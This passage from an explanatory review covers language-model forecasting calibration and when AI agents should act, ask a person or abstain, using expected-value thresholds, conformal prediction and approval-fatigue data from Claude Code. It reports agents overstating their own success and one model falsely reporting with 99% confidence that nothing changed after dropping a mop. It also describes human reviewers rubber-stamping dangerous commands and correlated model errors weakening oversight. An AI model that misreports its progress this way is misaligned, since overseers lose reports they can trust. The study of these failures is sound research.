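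On balance, models seem to update their forecasts too little on strong evidence, such as decisive news shortly before an event, and too much on weak evidence, such as a political rumour. People make the same two errors in laboratory experiments. The pattern is more tentative for models because the studies of them did not control how strong each piece of news was. The pattern suggests that a model will revise its forecast too much after the first ambiguous reports of a regime change, then too little once the evidence becomes clear.

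### Longer reasoning

Builders can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, but Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that this can make models overconfident. In their theory, a model commits to an answer early, and each further step of reasoning makes that answer look better supported without making it more likely to be right.

The paper tested the idea on 47 trick questions, with prompts that asked for four different amounts of reasoning. Only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed all four conditions. With no reasoning, it was right 46% of the time and its average confidence was 49 percentage points too high. With the most reasoning, it was right 74% of the time and its average confidence was 25 points too high. Overconfidence was smallest when the model reasoned most, which is close to the opposite of the claim in the paper's title.

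The paper also reports expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. It rises from 0.044 with no reasoning to 0.104 with a little, then falls to 0.015 with the most. These numbers can't be right for the same answers, because expected calibration error can never be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was at least 0.25. The study also found 58% of the responses to its prompts unusable. It is very weak evidence about forecasting.

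The Metaculus tournament is a better test. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and a version with more reasoning, and all eight scored higher with more reasoning. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning and 4.6 without. The eight comparisons are not fully independent because they used the same questions, but more reasoning seems to help on ordinary questions. These results don't settle whether it also helps when a model starts from an outdated premise, and the idea of early commitment remains plausible in that case.

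### Averaging, recalibrating and capping

Most builders average several forecasts. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. In TimeSeek, the best pair of models reduced Claude's shortfall against the market by 40%.

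Averaging repeated runs of a single model helps much less. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which asked four models whether cancer trials would be completed, found that repeated runs typically differed by about 2 percentage points. Noise of that size raises the expected Brier score by only 0.02², or 0.0004, and averaging five runs removes most of that increase. The exception was DeepSeek, whose answer jumped between 0% and 100% on about a fifth of the trials, and averaging helps such a model much more.

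Averaging can't remove outdated base rates, which models with similar training data and cutoffs are likely to share.

The most common recalibration map is Platt scaling, which is log-odds scaling plus a constant that shifts all forecasts toward yes or no. Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved the average Brier score of bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Because the Brier score squares errors, an improvement of 0.016 corresponds to a typical correction of about √0.016, or 13 percentage points. It is about fifty times the improvement that averaging five similar runs would bring. In the cancer-trial study, Platt scaling improved DeepSeek's score from 0.223 to 0.148, compared with 0.193 for the base rate.

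A cap keeps forecasts within set limits. If a cap lowers a bot's forecast from 99% to 97%, the bot scores 2 points less on Metaculus's logarithmic scale when the event happens and 110 points more when it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the bot's average score if its 99% forecasts fail more than about 1.8% of the time. If they fail 5% of the time, the cap gains 3.6 points per forecast. If the bot is perfectly calibrated, so that they fail 1% of the time, the cap loses 0.9. For that small loss, caps limit the damage from misread questions and invented facts, and they become more valuable when a regime change makes confident forecasts fail more often.

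The survey evidence on capping forecasts is mixed. Among the prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, those who capped their forecasts tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.48. But in the spring 2026 survey of 58 bot makers, no feature had a statistically significant link with performance after Metaculus corrected for running 33 tests. The makers also disagreed about whether recalibration helps.

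### When last year's map misleads

A recalibration map fitted on last year's questions relies on the model making the same errors this year. Suppose a bot was too cautious last year, and the events it gave 85% happened 91% of the time. Its builder fits a map that turns 85% into 91%. After a regime change, only 70% of the events the bot gives 85% happen. The map then roughly doubles the avoidable part of the Brier score, from (0.85 − 0.70)² = 0.023 to (0.91 − 0.70)² = 0.044.

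A new mix of questions can also make the map wrong, as a new mix of clear and blurred images did for the classifier. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's average calibration error ranged from 15 to 22 percentage points across four sets of forecasting questions. Switching to a newer language model can also make the map wrong, since the new model's errors may differ.

*Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026) describes a more extreme failure. A language model scored daily headlines for their importance to US shares, and the researchers planned to use the scores to forecast the next day's market risk. The calibration, fitted on data from 2022, gave all the news scores a weight of zero, so the headlines had no effect on the final forecast. The researchers noticed only after collecting 856 more scores. Repairing the calibration to include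 the news did not improve the forecasts, so the scores may have contained little useful information. Builders should still check that the final forecast responds to a large change in the news, because a system that fails this check can't react to a regime change, however well calibrated it was in the year used to fit it.

Testing a new model on old questions is also risky, because its training data may include the answers. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models pretended not to know the answers. If builders fit a recalibration map on such a test, remembered answers will look like forecasting skill, and the map will push live forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. Builders should instead fit the map on forecasts that the same model made before the outcomes were known, and let it adjust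 forecasts only slightly until enough of those outcomes are known.

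## When an AI agent should act, ask or wait

A person can ignore a language model's forecast, but an AI agent acts on its own estimates by running commands, sending messages or moving objects. If it loses calibration, it will take actions it should have avoided. The harm depends on the possible gains and losses from each action.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose an action gains B if it succeeds and loses C if it fails, while doing nothing gains zero. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain from acting is

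pB − (1 − p)C

which is positive only if

p > C / (B + C)

If success gains B = 1 and failure loses C = 9, the agent should act only if its chance of success exceeds 90%. An agent that puts the chance at 95% expects to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 by acting. If the true chance is 80%, it loses 1.0 on average. If failure loses only 1, the threshold is 50%, so the agent should act despite the same error, but it gains 0.6 on average instead of the 0.9 it expected.

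Extra caution is therefore most useful when a plausible error in the probability would put it on the other side of the threshold, and when failure would cause serious or irreversible harm. If C is 99, the threshold is 99%. An agent needs about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that an action fails less than 1% of the time, and no agent has a relevant record that long just after a regime change.

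An agent may need to stop well before a regime change becomes the most likely explanation for its errors. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time in the old regime and 60% in the new one. If it needs at least a 90% chance of success to act, it should stop once the probability of a change exceeds about 14%. If it needs only a 50% chance, it should carry on even if the change is certain.

### Asking, testing and waiting

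An agent that shouldn't act yet can ask someone, look for more information, try something reversible, or abstain. The table compares some of these options for B = 1 and C = 9. In this example, the agent can ask a person who always knows whether the action will work, but asking reduces the payoff by 0.5. The agent can also try the action on a copy, which gives half the gain if it works and loses only 1 if it fails.

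| Option | Expected gain if p is 95% | Expected gain if p is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Ask, then act if the answer is yes | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Try it on a copy | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

An agent that is 95% confident will act, which is the worst option if the true probability is 80%. Asking or testing is only slightly worse than acting if the 95% estimate is accurate, and much better if the agent is overconfident.

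A perfectly reliable answer is worth the smaller of pB and (1 − p)C. If the agent would otherwise act, the answer saves it C whenever the action would have failed. If it would otherwise abstain, the answer gains it B whenever the action would have worked. In this example, the answer is worth 0.45 when p is 95% and 0.80 when p is 80%, and its value peaks at 0.90 at the threshold. An overconfident agent also asks too rarely, because it underestimates what the answer is worth.

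*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this reasoning to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues apply it to language-model agents by comparing the expected gain from a question with the effort it demands of the user. They argue that a fixed confidence threshold needs tuning for each task and ignores differences in stakes.

A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on this principle by having them plan from written records while a person knows facts missing from those records. A solver computes how much worse the plan would be if each fact stayed unknown, and some facts make no difference. An agent working long after its knowledge cutoff could apply the same principle by asking first about possible changes that would alter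 its next step.

Waiting can be an easy way to gather information if news will arrive anyway. The downside is any part of the gain from acting that is lost through delay.

### Rules that trigger a request for help

In selective prediction, a system answers when its estimated risk of error is low enough and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces the idea to a rejection rule by Chow and adds the cost of review and the reviewer's own error rate to the calculation.

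Robotics researchers have often used conformal prediction for this. In Ren, Dixit and colleagues' *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a system called KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system keeps every option above a cutoff. The researchers choose the cutoff from 400 earlier examples so that the remaining set contains the right option at the desired rate.
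4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

When sorting toy food with a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo succeeded 74% of the time. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Without help, the success rate was 38%. A simpler rule had a similar success rate but asked at 72% of steps.

Like other conformal methods, KnowNo assumes that new situations resemble the earlier examples. It also assumes that people answer correctly. When Ren and colleagues switched to a language model that was worse at choosing between options, they set the cutoff using that model's own probabilities, so the system still met its target by asking more often. After a regime change, the old cutoff stays in place, so the robot may not ask more often even if it makes more mistakes.

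Later work has tried to reduce unnecessary questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the model consider what the user might intend before it evaluates the possible actions, which makes the sets smaller. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to need less help and reports that this works on tasks and environments unlike those used for training and calibration. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold by running whole tasks, since one doubtful step can make all the later steps fail.

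Conformal sets control the error rate across all cases, which can be lower than the error rate in the cases where an agent acts alone. Suppose 90 of 100 sets contain the right option, and the agent acts only on the 40 sets that have a single option. If eight of the ten misses are among those 40, the agent is wrong 20% of the time it acts.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem under distribution shift. Two small language models chose from fixed lists of options, for example to identify what a bank customer wants. The study tested three trained versions of each model on nine shifted datasets, or 27 tests per model. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the cases the model answered. The table lists the smaller model's results first.

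| Rule for answering | Cases answered | Errors among answers | Tests that missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set has one option | 54%, 74% | 24.5%, 12.1% | 14, 9 |
| Top probability above a certified threshold | 43%, 56% | 16.0%, 7.7% | 15, 5 |
| Learned risk score below a certified threshold | 38%, 56% | 6.4%, 4.8% | 5, 3 |

A threshold is certified when a cautious estimate of its error rate on separate calibration data stays below the target. The learned score also depends on the number of options and how close the top two are. Saeed and colleagues trained it partly on two other kinds of shift, which probably helped. Practising on past shifts seems better than relying on a guarantee that assumes no shift.

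When the target error rate was 5%, the researchers' full system answered none of the shifted cases with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one, because it had too few calibration cases to certify a rate that low. Some shifts also leave no good confidence threshold. On two of the datasets, among the 5% of cases where the smaller model was most confident, it was wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

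### How well agents predict their own success

All these rules need a useful estimate of the chance of success, and agents' own estimates are usually much too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) instead asked models for an estimate before they began tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, using an easier and a harder set.

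| Model | Tasks | Actual success | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 35% | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 22% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 27% | 34 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal, easier | 73% | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal, harder | 62% | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal, easier | 42% | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal, harder | 22% | 41 |

If each success gained 1 and each failure lost 1, GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate of a 73% chance of success would imply an average gain of 0.46 per task, but acting on every task would lose an average of 0.30.

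On the harder terminal tasks, the models' estimates fell by almost as much as their success rates. This is mildly encouraging, but these tasks probably looked harder, whereas a regime change can make an action riskier without changing its description.

An agent also needs to tell likely successes from likely failures. Researchers measure this by the chance that a randomly chosen success was given a higher estimated probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is no better than guessing. For the reviews in Kaddour's experiment, the figure was only 51% to 58%. A recalibration map almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error. But when the original estimates contain so little information, a calibrated map has to give nearly every task a probability close to 35%. An agent that acts only above 50% would then avoid losses by abstaining from almost every task, which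 would make the agent useless.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so it did not help distinguish them. For the other two models, it lowered estimates more for bad solutions, though the differences could be due to chance. The review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, which is a small expense compared with a costly failure.

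Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models' estimates of their own success affect their decisions. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete half of them. The models made approximately rational decisions given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet became more selective but no better at recognising which contracts it could complete, so experience mainly corrected its general level of confidence.

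Newer models still make similar mistakes. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated rooms. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress, for example by making the agent drop an object. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one case, a model picked up a mop, dropped it, and reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. When models wrongly reported progress, they tended to become more confident of finishing the task.

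Yang and colleagues found that confidence still distinguished right from wrong reports better than chance in all eight models, and that a simple recalibration map fitted on tasks of the same kind reduced each model's calibration error.

Training can improve the estimates too. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for stating probabilities that matched the outcome of its task. Its average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A regime change could make that knowledge obsolete by changing which tasks are hard. Giving agents more information may hold up better. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that fuller task information reduced calibration error, while more reasoning had almost no effect.

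### The costs of too much caution

People stop reading an agent's questions when it asks about everything. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

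Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product, and testers in an artificial environment had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain without some kind of fatigue.

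A request for approval helps only if the reviewer catches enough mistakes. Return to an action with an 80% chance of success, B = 1 and C = 9, and suppose the reviewer approves every good action and catches a share s of the bad ones. The expected gain, before the cost of the reviewer's time, is

0.8 − 0.2 × (1 − s) × 9

Asking a reviewer is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 56% of the bad actions. The expected gain from asking is 0.60 when the reviewer catches 89% of them, but −0.76 when the reviewer catches 13.6%, in which case the agent would do better to abstain.

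Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users give more attention to a few questions about important choices than to a stream of routine ones, although plans may simply give them more to disagree with.

A regime change can also overload reviewers. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases a day and normally refers 50 of them to people who can review 80. If it becomes less sure and refers 200, the backlog grows by 120 cases a day. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, show that the best rule depends on the queue. The agent should refer a case only if

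(1 − accuracy) × cost of an error > cost of referring one more case

where the right-hand side includes the delay imposed on later cases. If an error costs 10 and a referral costs 1, the agent should refer cases where its accuracy is below 90%. If a backlog raises the cost of a referral to 4, the cutoff falls to 60%. This uses reviewers' time well, but it also means the agent accepts more errors just when errors have become more common. For actions whose failure is very costly, abstaining until a reviewer is free may be better.

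### Outcomes the agent never sees

Sometimes an agent can see the outcome of an action only by taking it. A bank that stops lending to pilots after air travel collapses won't find out when they become safe borrowers again. An overcautious agent can stay that way indefinitely because it stops collecting the evidence that would correct it.

In the system that Saketos and colleagues study, missing feedback has the opposite effect. The system learns whether a language model's answer was right only if it sends the case to an expert. If the first few reviews make the model look reliable, the system stops sending similar cases and may never discover its mistake. Their solution is to act on a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. For a system that will handle 50,000 cases, their formula gives these estimates when 90% of reviewed answers are right:

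| Reviews | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the system assumes | 16% | 68% | 84% |

The system therefore refers many cases at first and fewer as it learns. But the method assumes that accuracy at each confidence level never changes, so after a regime change the 1,000 old reviews would make the system rely on the model too much. I would discount old reviews and always send a small random sample of cases for review, however confident the system is. An agent that sees outcomes only when it acts can get equivalent evidence by occasionally taking small, reversible actions of the kind it has been avoiding.

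*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adapts conformal prediction to intermittent feedback. The robot asks for more feedback when its uncertainty suggests that the expert it is copying has started to behave differently.

### Many copies, one mistake

Asking another copy of the same model is a poor substitute for asking a person. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the errors of agents built on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

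Models from different companies can also agree on a wrong answer. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before the work began, all three gave the same verdict on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared verdicts were right. When told to look for bugs in finished solutions, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared verdicts were right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

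Agents that see one another's answers can do even worse. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage of 90% conformal sets fell to 74% when the other agents unanimously gave a wrong answer. The question had not changed, so a monitor that flags only unusual inputs would miss the problem. Builders can avoid it by collecting each agent's estimate before the agents see one another's answers.

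Shared errors also affect how cautious each copy should be. Suppose 1,000 copies each take an action with a 10% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, about 100 copies will fail, almost certainly between 70 and 130. If all the copies' actions depend on the same assumption, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 fail at once. The average number of failures is the same, but a simultaneous failure may do more damage per copy, for example because nobody has time to repair it. If the extra damage doubles C from 9 to 18, the threshold for acting rises from 90% to about 95%.

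However, when copies share their errors, a few can test an action for the rest. If all 1,000 would fail for the same reason, the first to act will reveal the problem, provided the others wait for the result.
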